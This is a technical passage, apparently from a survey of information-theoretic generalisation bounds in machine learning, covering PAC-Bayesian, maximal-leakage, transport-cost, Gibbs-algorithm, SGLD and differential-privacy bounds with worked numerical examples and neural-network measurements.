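Let h(Q) be a convex function of a law Q on hypotheses, with h(P_W) = 0, and measure dependence by H = E h(P(W|S)). For mutual information, h(Q) = D(Q‖P_W). The function h is α-strongly convex in some norm if it always lies above its tangents by at least (α/2)‖Q − Q′‖², where Q′ is the point of contact. The dual norm ‖f‖_* is the most that the average of f can change when the law moves by at most 1 in the original norm. Write ℓ̄(w,z) = ℓ(w,z) − L_μ(w) for the centred loss. The theorem is

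|expected gap| ≤ √(4H · E‖ℓ̄(·,Z)‖_*² / (αn)).

The proof resembles that of the original information bound, but the convex conjugate of H replaces the logarithm of the exponential moment. The proof bounds how much this conjugate grows as examples are added one at a time. The first-order effect of each new example is its centred loss averaged over hypotheses that depend only on earlier examples, and this average is zero. Strong convexity limits the second-order effect to λ²E‖ℓ̄(·,Z)‖_*²/(αn²). Summing this over the n examples and choosing the best λ gives the result.

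For KL divergence, the height above the tangent at Q′ is D(Q‖Q′). This is at least 2TV² by Pinsker's inequality, so KL divergence is strongly convex with α = 1 in a norm equal to twice the total variation. The dual norm is the largest absolute value of the centred loss over all hypotheses. The resulting bound is 0.053 for a choice among 1,000 hypotheses with 10,000 examples and losses between 0 and 1, which is looser than the 0.019 from the sub-Gaussian version. But it requires only that the largest absolute value have a finite second moment, so it also covers heavy-tailed losses, and it bounds the gap in both directions.

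The χ²-divergence, which averages the squared deviation of the density ratio from 1, gives a bound that uses the variance of the loss. Bounds based on a related family of divergences allow the loss to have infinite variance, but they shrink more slowly as the number of training examples n grows. If only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/3). These divergences give more weight to large density ratios than KL divergence does, so they can be infinite when KL divergence is finite.

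Smoothing brings in the geometry. Lugosi and Neu take h to be the KL divergence after adding normal noise to both laws, which is at most 𝕎₂²/(2τ²). If the loss has derivatives of every order, all below a fixed limit, the resulting bound is of order

√(d · E 𝕎₂(P(W|S), P_W)² / n)

for d parameters. The whole-sample Wasserstein bound for Lipschitz losses had no factor of 1/√n. Here the factor returns, at the price of a much smoother loss and a dependence on dimension. The noise level can also stay fixed as n grows, because the noise enters only the measure of dependence and never the loss.

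Total variation itself is not strongly convex, so the theorem does not apply to it. Lugosi and Neu leave open whether one can prove strong convexity for the Wasserstein distances without using noise. They also conjecture that the bound does not need derivatives of every order.

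## From average guarantees to guarantees with high probability

Most of the bounds so far limit the gap averaged over samples and over the algorithm's random choices. Someone who trains a model once needs to know about that one run, and a small average gap doesn't rule out a large gap on rare runs. For example, suppose an algorithm, which we'll call the occasional memoriser, receives 1,000 fixed inputs with coin-toss labels. It ignores the labels and always predicts 0 on 99% of runs, and stores every label on the other 1%. Its expected gap is 0.005, but one run in a hundred has a gap of 1/2.

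### The price of a small failure probability

Suppose I(S;W) is at most ε and the loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ for every fixed hypothesis. Xu and Raginsky show that the gap exceeds α in absolute value with probability at most β if the sample size is

n = (8σ²/α²)(ε/β + log(2/β)).

With β = 0.01, the formula multiplies the information by 100. For a choice among 1,000 hypotheses, with losses between 0 and 1 and α = 0.1, it requires about 139,000 examples. A hypothesis fixed in advance needs 265 examples. Applying Markov's inequality to the earlier bound on the average absolute gap would give a requirement of 3.8 million.

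The proof runs the algorithm on about 1/β independent samples and picks the run with the largest absolute gap. The information in all the runs together is at most ε/β, and choosing the run and sign adds at most log(2/β). The earlier argument then bounds the average of this largest gap. If each run had a gap above α with probability more than β, the largest gap would exceed α more than half the time, so its average would be above α/2, which contradicts the bound at the stated sample size.

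Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, have a shorter argument with better constants. Let p be the probability of a large gap under the joint law of S and W, and q its probability under the product law. By the data processing inequality, recording only whether the gap is large cannot increase the KL divergence, so

I(S;W) ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≥ p log(1/q) − log 2.

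For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives q ≤ 2 exp(−2nα²), and therefore

p ≤ (I(S;W) + log 2)/(2nα² − log 2).

This reduces the 139,000 examples to about 38,000, but the sample size still grows as 1/β.

No bound that uses only I(S;W) can avoid this growth, because mutual information is an average over runs, and a little information on every run can give the same average as a lot on a few runs. With 1,000 examples, the occasional memoriser has 0.01 × 1,000 log 2 ≈ 6.9 nats of information about its sample, about as much as a free choice among 1,000 hypotheses. The memoriser has a gap of 1/2 on 1% of runs, and the bound of Bassily and colleagues allows 1.5%. For the choice among 1,000 hypotheses, the probability of such a gap is below 10⁻²¹³.

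The example doesn't require a randomised algorithm. Bassily and colleagues construct a deterministic learner for data whose labels are all 1. They fix roughly 2ⁿ/n sets of inputs, each covering at most half of a very large domain. If the whole sample falls inside one of these sets, the learner predicts 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere. Otherwise it predicts 1 everywhere. The training error is always zero, and the mutual information stays below a constant for every n, yet the expected risk is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/n.

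### PAC-Bayesian bounds

PAC-Bayesian bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") reduce the cost of a small β from 1/β to log(1/β). They do this by measuring dependence on the actual sample instead of averaging it over samples. Let Q be a law on hypotheses that the learner chooses before seeing the data, known as the prior. McAllester's bound of 2003 says that, for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − β over samples, every law P on hypotheses satisfies

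E_P L_μ(W) ≤ E_P L_S(W) + √((D(P‖Q) + log(n/β))/(2(n − 1))).

P may depend on the sample, and the usual choice is the algorithm's output law P(W|S). The proof has three steps:

1. For fixed w, the gap g(S,w) is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1/(2√n). If G is an independent standard normal variable, exp(2(n − 1)g²) is the average of exp(2√(n−1) G g) over G. Averaging over S first gives at most exp((n − 1)G²/(2n)), and the average of that over G is √n.
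2. Q does not depend on S, so the average of exp(2(n − 1)g²) over both S and a hypothesis drawn from Q is also at most √n. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − β the sample is one for which E_Q exp(2(n − 1)g²) ≤ √n/β ≤ n/β.
3. For such a sample, the Donsker–Varadhan formula with F = 2(n − 1)g² gives 2(n − 1) E_P g² ≤ D(P‖Q) + log(n/β). Since (E_P g)² ≤ E_P g², the bound follows.

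McAllester's version has n where this argument gives √n. Only the second step is probabilistic, and it does not involve P, so the bound holds for all P at once.

If an algorithm deterministically chooses one of 1,000 hypotheses and the prior is uniform, D(P‖Q) is log 1000 whichever hypothesis it chooses. With 10,000 examples and β = 0.01, the high-probability bound is 0.032, compared with a bound of 0.019 on the expected gap. Reducing β to one in a million raises the high-probability bound only to 0.039.

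Another form of the bound fixes a number λ > 0 in advance and limits the average gap under P to (D(P‖Q) + log(1/β))/λ + λσ²/(2n). In the same example, the divergence is known beforehand, so the learner can choose the best λ and get a bound of 0.024. In general the divergence depends on the sample, and Banerjee and Montúfar warn that optimising λ then requires a union bound over a range of values, which loosens the result. They point out two published results that omit this correction.

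The guarantee concerns the average over hypotheses drawn from P, so it can still fail to cover rare failures caused by the algorithm's own randomness. For the occasional memoriser, a prior that puts 99% of its mass on "always predict 0" and spreads the rest evenly over all tables gives D(P(W|S)‖Q) = 6.9 and a bound of 0.096. This bound is correct for the average over draws but gives no useful guarantee when the draw is a stored table.

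A bound for a single draw replaces D(P‖Q) with log(dP/dQ) at the drawn hypothesis. The proof is the same, except that it applies Markov's inequality over both the sample and the draw. For the memoriser, when the output ignores the labels, the log ratio is zero and the bound is 0.076. When the output is a stored table, the log ratio is 693 and the bound is 0.59, just above the true gap of 1/2.

### The best prior

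The prior affects the bound only through D(P(W|S)‖Q). The average of this divergence over samples is I(S;W) + D(P_W‖Q), which follows from splitting the log ratio of P(W|S) to Q at P_W. The second term is zero when Q = P_W and positive otherwise, so I(S;W) is the smallest average divergence that any prior can achieve. The mutual-information bound on the expected gap is therefore a PAC-Bayesian bound with the best prior. Banerjee and Montúfar call P_W the oracle prior, because it averages the output distribution over samples from the unknown μ.

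The algorithm in the earlier example returns the same one of 1,000 hypotheses 99% of the time. With a uniform prior, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats on every sample. The best prior reduces it to 0.125 nats on average, but using that prior requires knowing which hypothesis the algorithm will favour.

The factor 1/β in the first bound also comes from using the best prior, Q = P_W. With this prior, the divergence has mean I(S;W) over samples, and Markov's inequality guarantees only that it stays below I(S;W)/β with probability at least 1 − β. With a known prior, one can calculate the divergence for the actual sample, so Markov's inequality isn't needed.

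### Measures that control the tail

Another way to get a logarithmic cost is to use a measure of dependence that gives more weight to rare, strongly dependent outcomes. **Maximal leakage** gives them the most. For discrete samples and outputs, it is

𝓛(S→W) = log Σ_w max_s P(w|s),

where the maximum is over all samples that can occur. To bound the probability of a large gap, take each hypothesis w in turn and let A_w be the set of samples on which its gap exceeds α. Then

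P(|gap| > α) = Σ_w Σ_{s∈A_w} P(s)P(w|s) ≤ Σ_w max_s P(w|s) · P(S ∈ A_w) ≤ 2 exp(𝓛(S→W) − nα²/(2σ²)).

Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019) derive several tail bounds, including this one, in *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage*. When the output is independent of the sample, the leakage is zero and this bound becomes Hoeffding's inequality.

The drawback is a larger dependence term. Leakage is never smaller than I(S;W), and for the occasional memoriser leakage is 689 nats while I(S;W) is 6.9 nats, so the leakage bound is vacuous even for a gap of 1/2.

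A practical advantage of leakage is that it depends on μ only through which samples are possible. If an algorithm averages n numbers between 0 and 1 and adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.04, its leakage is at most 2.4 nats for any μ. Bounds on leakage also add up over successive analyses of the same data, provided each bound holds whatever the earlier results were.

Between mutual information and leakage lies a family based on the **Rényi divergence** of order r > 1,

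D_r(P‖Q) = (1/(r − 1)) log E_Q[(dP/dQ)^r].

Let I_r be the smallest value of D_r(P_{S,W}‖P_S ⊗ Q) over all priors Q. It tends to I(S;W) as r approaches 1 and to the leakage as r grows. Esposito and colleagues show that

P(|gap| > α) ≤ 2 exp(((r − 1)/r)(I_r − nα²/(2σ²))).

Lowering the order r reduces the dependence term but makes the tail decay more slowly, and at r = 1 the bound is vacuous. The paper does not determine which order gives the best trade-off.

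The χ²-divergence is an f-divergence, the average under Q of a convex function of dP/dQ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the P-probability of any event by √((1 + χ²)q), where q is its Q-probability. The dependence term in the tail bound is then log(1 + χ²), which lies between I(S;W) and the leakage. For a fair bit copied with a 10% error rate, I(S;W) is 0.37 nats, log(1 + χ²) is 0.49 nats and the leakage is 0.59 nats. However, calculating χ² requires full knowledge of μ.

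The table gives the sample size each bound needs to keep the gap below 0.1 when a deterministic algorithm returns each of 1,000 hypotheses equally often.

| Bound | β = 0.01 | β = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis fixed in advance | 265 | 726 |
| Maximal leakage | 611 | 1,071 |
| Order 2, or χ² | 841 | 1,762 |
| McAllester, uniform prior | 918 | 1,400 |
| Mutual information, Bassily and colleagues | 38,000 | 380 million |
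| Mutual information, Xu and Raginsky | 139,000 | 1.4 billion |

Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, derive such inequalities by a single method. They extend to every f-divergence a step that Bassily and colleagues used for KL divergence. The step is that the divergence between P and Q is at least the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities P(A) and Q(A), where A is the event of interest. They prove that no test function that depends only on whether A occurs can give a tighter bound. The method reproduces the best earlier inequalities for KL divergence and χ², and gives tighter ones for several other divergences, including the squared Hellinger distance.

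Their new inequality uses the hockey-stick divergence E_γ(P‖Q), the largest value of P(A) − γQ(A) over all events A. It follows directly that

P(A) ≤ γQ(A) + E_γ(P‖Q).

At γ = 1 this divergence is the total variation, which is 0.01 for the occasional memoriser. The inequality then bounds the probability of a gap above 0.1 by almost exactly 0.01, which is the true probability, whereas the mutual information bound is 0.39. For the algorithm in the table, setting γ = 1,000 makes the divergence zero and recovers the leakage bound. The same formula therefore works for both algorithms, but each needs a different γ, and finding the right one requires knowing how the dependence is distributed.

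Liu and colleagues also apply the inequality to approximate differential privacy, which allows an extra probability δ on top of the factor e^ε. Leakage can be infinite for such algorithms, but the hockey-stick divergence has a useful upper bound. The resulting tail bound contains unspecified constants, and they say numerical study is still needed to show how tight it is for practical algorithms.

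### Replacing the divergence with a transport cost

KL-based PAC-Bayesian bounds are infinite if the output law puts mass where the prior has none, as when the algorithm is deterministic and the prior is continuous. Bounds based on transport distances avoid this problem. According to *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Beck, Ochs and Fadili, 2026), Amit and co-authors (2022) derived PAC-Bayesian bounds from distances that compare averages over a class of test functions, including total variation and the Wasserstein distance of order 1. Viallard and co-authors (2023) also used the order-1 distance, and proposed learning algorithms that minimise objectives based on it.

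In October 2026, Beck, Ochs and Fadili extended the approach to general transport costs. Let c(w,v) ≥ 0 be the cost of moving a unit of mass from hypothesis w to hypothesis v, and let OT_c(P,Q) be the smallest average cost over all couplings. Their regularity condition concerns the squared gap:

g(S,w)² − g(S,v)² ≤ C_n c(w,v) for all w and v and almost every sample.

For losses between 0 and 1, it follows that, with probability at least 1 − β, every P satisfies

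E_P L_μ(W) ≤ E_P L_S(W) + √(C_n OT_c(P,Q) + log(n/β)/(2(n − 1))).

The first two steps of McAllester's proof bound the average squared gap under the prior Q by log(n/β)/(2(n − 1)). Moving the mass from Q to P by an optimal transport plan raises this average by at most C_n OT_c(P,Q). This transport argument replaces the Donsker–Varadhan step, so P and Q need not overlap, and the prior can even be a single hypothesis.

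In McAllester's bound, the divergence is divided by 2(n − 1). The transport cost here has no such factor, so if the distance between the prior and the output stays fixed as n grows, the bound goes to zero only if C_n does. For total variation, c = 1 for any two distinct hypotheses, and the condition always holds with C_n = 1 because the squared gap is at most 1. With this C_n, if the total variation between P and Q is 0.5, the bound stays above 0.7 for every n.

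Beck and colleagues use uniform convergence to get a constant C_n that shrinks as n grows. If no hypothesis in the class has an absolute gap above u, then C_n = u² works for total variation. A u that holds with high probability follows from the VC dimension or from the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random signs. If the VC dimension is finite, C_n is of order 1/n, which recovers a bound by Amit and co-authors.

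Although u already bounds every gap, the transport term gives a smaller bound when the class is rich and the output law stays close to the prior. If u is 0.2 and the total variation is 0.1, for example, the transport bound is 0.069. In other cases the transport bound is larger than u. With 10,000 examples, β = 0.01 and a uniform prior over 1,000 hypotheses, a deterministic choice gets a transport bound of 0.037, while the uniform bound is 0.025.

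For other cost functions, we must control both the limit u on the size of the gap and how much the gap changes between hypotheses. If it changes by at most K c(w,v), its square changes by at most 2uK c(w,v). Beck and colleagues control both u and K for linear regression with bounded data and parameters, where u and K shrink as 1/√n and C_n as 1/n. For losses between 0 and 1, they remark that C_n = K is enough, but this omits a factor of 2.

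Their theorem also covers Wasserstein distances of order p > 1, where the cost is the distance to the power p. On a convex set of parameters, however, a function that changes by at most a constant multiple of |w − v|^p between any two points w and v has zero slope everywhere, so it must be constant. This condition is therefore useful only when hypotheses are separated, as on a finite grid.

Beck and colleagues used such a grid to compare the bounds on simulated two-dimensional regression. The prior and the output distribution were normal distributions restricted to the grid, with different means and the same standard deviation. When the standard deviation was 0.05 or less, the KL divergence was too large for the computer to represent, while the transport bounds remained informative. At larger standard deviations, the two distributions overlapped more and the KL bound was tighter.

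## Calculating the dependence for actual training methods

In the small examples so far, we could write down the distribution of the output and calculate how strongly it depends on the sample. We cannot do this for a neural network, because I(S;W) depends on the unknown μ and on the joint distribution of millions of parameters. Researchers either choose an algorithm whose dependence has a known upper bound, or train the same network many times and estimate the dependence.

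### The Gibbs algorithm

The expected risk is the training error plus the gap, so one could look for the output law that minimises E L_S(W) + I(S;W)/β. The constant β > 0, called the inverse temperature, sets the weight of the training error. Since I(S;W) depends on μ, Xu and Raginsky replace it with the average of D(P(W|S)‖Q) for a law Q fixed in advance. For each sample s, the task is then to find the law P that minimises

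E_P L_s(W) + D(P‖Q)/β.

The solution is the Gibbs algorithm P*, whose density relative to Q is

exp(−βL_s(w)) / E_Q exp(−βL_s(W)).

To check this, take the logarithm of the density and average it under any P. The objective becomes

D(P‖P*)/β − (1/β) log E_Q exp(−βL_s(W)).

Only the first term depends on P, and it is zero when P = P*.

At β = 0 the algorithm draws from Q regardless of the data. As β grows, it approaches empirical risk minimisation. If Q gives two hypotheses the same probability and their training errors differ by 0.01, the one with the lower error is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the other at β = 100 and 22,000 times as likely at β = 1,000.

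The Gibbs algorithm has an exact formula for its gap. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Gibbs Algorithm with Symmetrized KL information*, prove that

expected gap = [I(S;W) + D(P_S ⊗ P_W ‖ P_{S,W})]/β.

The second term is the mutual information with the two laws swapped. Adding the two divergences cancels the terms in P_W and leaves the average of log P(W|S) under the joint law minus its average under the product law. For the Gibbs algorithm, log P(w|s) is −βL_s(w) plus a term that depends only on w and a term that depends only on s. Each of these two terms has the same average under both laws, so they cancel. The sum is therefore β times the difference in average empirical risk, which is β times the gap. The proof does not require the examples to be independent.

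Combining the formula with the mutual information bound gives the rate. Write Δ for the expected gap. The formula implies I(S;W) ≤ βΔ, and the earlier bound says Δ² ≤ 2σ²I(S;W)/n. Together they give

Δ ≤ 2σ²β/n,

which is β/(2n) for losses between 0 and 1.

This bound becomes useless as β grows, but the exact formula remains useful. Suppose the algorithm estimates the mean of a normal variable with variance 1 from 100 examples, using squared error and a normal Q with variance 1. At β = 50, the two divergences add up to 0.99 nats and the gap is 0.0198. As β increases, the divergences grow without bound, while the gap approaches 0.02, its value for the sample mean. *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) uses the exact formula to study the gap as β goes to infinity.

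The choice of β has to balance the gap against the training error. Always returning the best hypothesis w* gives the objective an average value of L_μ(w*) + log(1/Q(w*))/β, and the Gibbs algorithm does at least as well. Its excess risk is therefore at most

log(1/Q(w*))/β + β/(2n).

With 1,000 hypotheses, a uniform Q and 10,000 examples, the best β is 372 and the bound is 0.037, half of it from the generalisation gap. Xu and Raginsky's published figure for this case corresponds to 0.026, but the β they choose gives 0.039. If Q puts half its mass on w*, the bound falls to 0.012. The bound for empirical risk minimisation is 0.019, so the Gibbs algorithm has the better guarantee only when Q reflects good prior knowledge.

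### Adding noise to gradient descent

Sampling from the Gibbs law is hard when hypotheses have many parameters. A practical relative is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Like stochastic gradient descent (SGD), it repeatedly moves the parameters a short way against the gradient of the loss, but it also adds normal noise:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η_t ∇ℓ(W_{t−1}, X_t) + ξ_t.

Here X_t is the training example for step t, η_t is the step size, and ξ_t has standard deviation τ_t in each of the d coordinates. Under suitable conditions, a continuous-time version of SGLD converges to the Gibbs distribution. Negrea and colleagues suspect that real training stops well before it converges, so they analyse the individual steps.

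Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, began this line of work. They assume that no gradient is longer than L and that the choice of examples does not depend on the parameters. The argument runs as follows:

1. The output is a function of the path W_1, …, W_T, so by the data processing inequality I(S;W) is at most the information between the sample and the whole path.
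2. The chain rule splits this into one term per step. Given W_{t−1}, the next position depends on the data only through X_t.
3. The gradient step is a signal of length at most η_tL, to which the algorithm adds normal noise. Of all laws with a given variance, the normal law has the largest entropy, so the step reveals at most (d/2) log(1 + η_t²L²/(dτ_t²)) nats.

The expression in step 3 is the capacity of a Gaussian channel, and it never exceeds η_t²L²/(2τ_t²). Summing over steps gives

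|expected gap| ≤ √((σ²/n) Σ η_t²L²/τ_t²).

The bound holds for any function of the path, including the last position and the average of all positions. Pensia and colleagues also cover a noisy version of momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one, by treating position and velocity as a single vector. The information bound for this version is twice as large.

With τ_t² = η_t = 1/t, L = 1, losses between 0 and 1, and ten passes through 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.018. With L = 100 it is 1.8. Negrea and colleagues point out that the L of a deep network is extremely large or even infinite, so the bound is vacuous in the cases of most interest. Raising the noise lowers the bound, but in convex problems it also weakens the guarantee on the training loss. With constant step size and noise, the noise adds dτ²/(2η) to the guaranteed loss, and this term grows with the number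 of parameters, d.

### Gradient differences instead of gradient sizes

A large gradient carries little information about a particular example if all the other examples have nearly the same gradient. Negrea and colleagues use this in the random-subset bound. They leave out one example and predict each step from the others. The actual and predicted steps have normal distributions with the same variance, τ_t², and means that differ by η_t v_t. Here v_t is the difference between the actual and predicted gradients, which they call the gradient incoherence. The step therefore adds η_t²|v_t|²/(2τ_t²) to the divergence.

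Suppose training takes 10,000 steps, each using the average gradient over all 10,000 examples, with step size 0.01 and noise variance 2 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose also that every gradient has length at most 1 and that no example's gradient differs from the average of the others by more than 1. Pensia and colleagues' bound on the mutual information is 25 nats per step, or 250,000 in total, which gives a vacuous bound of 3.5 on the generalisation gap. Leaving out one example changes the average gradient by at most 1/10,000, so the divergence is at most 0.0025 nats over the whole run and the bound on the gap is 0.035.

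When each step uses a small batch, the forecast is exact on every step that does not involve the omitted example. In Negrea and colleagues' experiments, the incoherence term was between 100 and 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient lengths in earlier bounds.

A coupling gives a similar result. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) considers training that uses each example only once. Replacing Z_i with a fresh example changes one update, by the step size times the difference between the two examples' gradients, divided by the batch size. The noise in that step converts this distance into a KL divergence, as blurring did earlier. Later steps cannot add information about Z_i, by the data processing inequality.

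Haghifam and colleagues apply the idea to the supersample, where only the coin flip for each pair is unknown. Their forecast weights the gradients of the two candidates by how likely each is to be the training example, given the path so far. Once the coin flip can be inferred almost with certainty from the path, the forecast is nearly exact and later steps add very little to the bound. A bound that sums unweighted gradient differences, by contrast, keeps growing as long as training continues.

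### Plain SGD and virtual noise

Most networks are trained without added noise. Each SGD update is then a deterministic function of the current parameters and the chosen examples, so with continuous data I(S;W) is typically infinite even if the order of the examples is random. Pensia and colleagues say that, for this reason, their results may not apply to SGD.

In 2021, Neu and co-authors found a way to use noise in the proof only. Training produces the usual path W_t, and the analysis adds accumulated noise to it:

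W̃_t = W_t + ξ_1 + … + ξ_t.

The gradients still come from the real path, so the noise has no effect on training. To bound I(S;W̃_T), the proof compares each noisy step with a step along the expected gradient at W̃_t, which does not depend on the sample. The two gradients differ for two reasons:

- a batch gradient differs from the expected gradient at W_t, with mean squared difference V_t;
- the expected gradient at W_t differs from the one at W̃_t, with mean squared difference Γ_t.

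Each step then adds at most η_t²(V_t + Γ_t)/τ_t² nats. (The published constant is twice as large.) The bound on the gap of the real output is

√((2σ²/n) Σ η_t²(V_t + Γ_t)/τ_t²) + penalty.

The penalty is the difference between how much the final noise changes the expected risk and how much it changes the empirical risk. It is small if the loss is flat around W_T, meaning that moving the parameters hardly changes the loss.

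More noise reduces the first part of the bound but can increase the second, the penalty. Suppose V_t = 1, η = 0.01 and τ = 0.001, and ignore Γ_t. After 1,000 steps the information is at most 100,000 nats, so with 60,000 examples the first part of the bound is 0.91. In a network with a million parameters, the accumulated noise has by then moved the parameter vector by a distance of about 32. For the whole bound to be small, the penalty must stay small at that distance, and more noise would increase the distance.

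The original method fixes the size and shape of the noise before training. Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, lets both depend on the earlier part of the run. The noise could then be larger in directions where past gradients varied most, for example. The difficulty is that the reference step must not use the training sample, and the run's history contains information about the sample. If the actual noise has covariance matrix Σ and the reference noise has Σ_ref, each step costs an extra

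½ E[tr(Σ_ref⁻¹Σ) − d + log(det Σ_ref / det Σ)].

This term can be large. It is about 2,300 nats per step if the actual variance is 10% above the reference variance in each of a million coordinates. It is zero if the noise schedule is fixed in advance or can be calculated from the noisy path alone.

*Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) also introduces auxiliary paths that may depend on the data, and combines them with Negrea and colleagues' forecasts.

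The virtual noise can also be added to the predictions instead of the parameters. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues, 2021) does this for deterministic algorithms. Let b be the root-mean-square change in the prediction on a training example when a fresh example replaces it. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is γ-Lipschitz in a one-dimensional prediction, the paper's bound is 2.83√(γb). With γ = 1 and b = 0.0001, this is 0.028. The replacement argument from the section on Wasserstein distance gives a bound of γb, which is 0.0001 here, about 280 times smaller than the bound obtained through information.

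### Limits from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the dependence without any analysis of the path. If an algorithm is ε-differentially private, replacing one example changes the log density of the output by at most ε, and the KL divergence between the old and new output laws is at most ε²/2. By convexity, I(W;Z_i|S_{−i}) has the same limit. These terms add up to at least I(S;W), so

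I(S;W) ≤ nε²/2.

For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap is therefore at most ε/2, half the bound that followed from Steinke and Zakynthinou's limit on CMI.

The Gibbs algorithm satisfies this definition with ε = 2β/n when losses lie between 0 and 1. Replacing one example changes every empirical risk by at most 1/n, so the numerator and denominator of the density each change by a factor of at most e^(β/n). Xu and Raginsky reason that replacing all n examples changes the log density by at most nε, which gives I(S;W) ≤ 2β and a gap of at most √(β/n). This bound on the gap is 0.19 for β = 372 and n = 10,000. The limit I(S;W) ≤ nε²/2 lowers it to β/n, or 0.037, and the exact formula gave 0.019.

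A privacy guarantee must hold for every possible data set, including those that μ would almost never produce, so it can be much stricter than generalisation requires. At ε = 1 the bound on the gap is 0.5. Approximate differential privacy, with its extra probability δ, does not limit mutual information, because an algorithm that publishes its entire sample with probability δ meets the definition but has infinite I(S;W) if the data are continuous.

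### Measurements on neural networks

Functional CMI, which depends only on predictions, made it possible to measure an information bound on networks trained in the ordinary way.

Harutyunyan and colleagues first trained a four-layer convolutional network with about 200,000 parameters to distinguish 4s from 9s in MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. They fixed the random seed to make training deterministic. With only 75 training examples, the bound was below 1 and not far from the true gap. Results were similar with up to 4,000 examples and with a network of about 3 million parameters. The larger network had a gap of about 0.01 with 4,000 examples.

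Their second experiment used ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network already trained on the much larger ImageNet data set. They trained it further on 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 images from CIFAR-10. The bound was about three times the gap at all three sizes. With 20,000 images, the gap was 0.05 and the bound was 0.16.

They also trained both networks with SGLD to compare the functional CMI bound with Negrea and colleagues' gradient-based bound. On MNIST with 4,000 examples, the gradient-based bound was smaller until the twelfth epoch (pass through the data). Test accuracy levelled off after 16 epochs, and from then on the functional CMI bound stayed close to the generalisation gap while the gradient-based bound rose to very high values. On CIFAR-10 with 20,000 images, the functional CMI bound was already smaller after one epoch, at 0.1 compared with 0.45 for the gradient-based bound, when the gap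 was about 0.02.

The functional CMI bound was loose early in training, when it was large even though the generalisation gap was tiny. Harutyunyan and colleagues connect this with membership inference, which can succeed against models that generalise well.

Wang and Mao repeated these experiments with loss-difference information and several related bounds. For networks with few training errors, the tightest were of the form

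expected gap ≤ C_1V + (1/(C_2n)) Σ I(Λ_i;U_i),

where Λ_i is the 0–1 loss on one fixed member of pair i, and C_1 and C_2 are constants that satisfy a joint condition. In one version, V is close to the variance of the loss across the training examples, which is zero when there are no training errors. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, this bound was clearly below the best earlier CMI bound for small training errors. In an SGLD run on MNIST, Negrea and colleagues' bound was smaller than a closely related version only before the fifth epoch.

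No single bound was best in every setting. Wang and Mao also trained a linear classifier on artificial data with five input variables. The bound with V almost equalled the true gap when there were two cleanly separated classes. With ten overlapping classes, which made training errors frequent, only the loss-difference bound that does not condition on the supersample stayed below 1 at every sample size.

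### What estimation does to the guarantee

All the CMI figures in these experiments are estimates. For each supersample, the experimenters drew many sets of coins and trained the network once per set. The table gives the number of training runs at each sample size.

| Experiment | Supersamples | Sets of coins for each | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, functional CMI | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| CIFAR-10, functional CMI | 1 | 40 | 40 |
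| MNIST, loss differences | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| CIFAR-10, loss differences | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Linear classifier, loss differences | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |

For each pair, Harutyunyan and colleagues counted how often each combination of predictions and coin flip occurred, then calculated the mutual information from those frequencies. This plug-in estimate has a bias of order 1/k, where k is the number of training runs per supersample. Averaging over more supersamples does not remove the bias.

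The error can make the bound too large. Suppose the prediction on a pair is equally likely to be either of two outcomes, independently of the coin. The true information is zero, but the observed frequencies in 30 runs will rarely show exact independence, so the estimated bound for such a pair averages about 0.15.

The error can also make the bound too small, which is worse for a guarantee. Suppose a network classifies both members of a pair correctly on 99% of runs and misclassifies only the held-out member on the other 1%. The loss difference then carries 0.0069 nats of information about the coin, and the correct square-root bound for this pair is 0.12. But 30 runs have a 74% chance of containing no errors, which would make the estimate zero. The estimated bound averages about 0.06, half the correct value.

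In this example the estimated information is about right on average, and the problem comes from taking the square root for each pair separately. Averaging the information over pairs before taking the root avoids this, but generally gives a looser bound. Wang and Mao's unconditional version is also easier to estimate, because it allows pooling data from different supersamples.

An estimated bound can therefore lie below the true bound, and in principle below the gap itself. A guarantee would require an upper confidence limit on the information. The error bars in Harutyunyan and colleagues' plots show the spread between supersamples rather than this limit, and the CIFAR-10 experiment had only one supersample.

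The experiments also require as many held-out examples as training examples, and the average loss on the held-out examples is itself an estimate of the risk. With 20,000 held-out images, this estimate has a standard error of at most 0.0035 and needs one training run instead of 40. Measuring the bounds is more useful for testing whether they rise and fall with the generalisation gap than for estimating the risk.

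Estimating I(S;W) itself is harder still. Neural estimators of mutual information typically train a second network as F in the Donsker–Varadhan formula to maximise the right-hand side. This approximates the information from below, so using the estimate in an upper bound on the gap does not give a guarantee. Gradient-based bounds do not have this problem, because they start from an upper limit on the information, and only the average of that limit over runs needs estimating.

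Limiting what the output can store bounds the mutual information without estimating it. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* restricts training to a random subspace of the parameters, drawn independently of the data. Only the coordinates within that subspace can carry information about the sample. If 250 coordinates are stored in 8 bits each, the information is at most 2,000 bits, or 1,386 nats. With 60,000 examples and losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most 0.11, however many parameters the full network has. This limit needs no retraining and holds for every μ, but a network confined to so few dimensions may have a higher training error.

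## Comparison with uniform-convergence bounds

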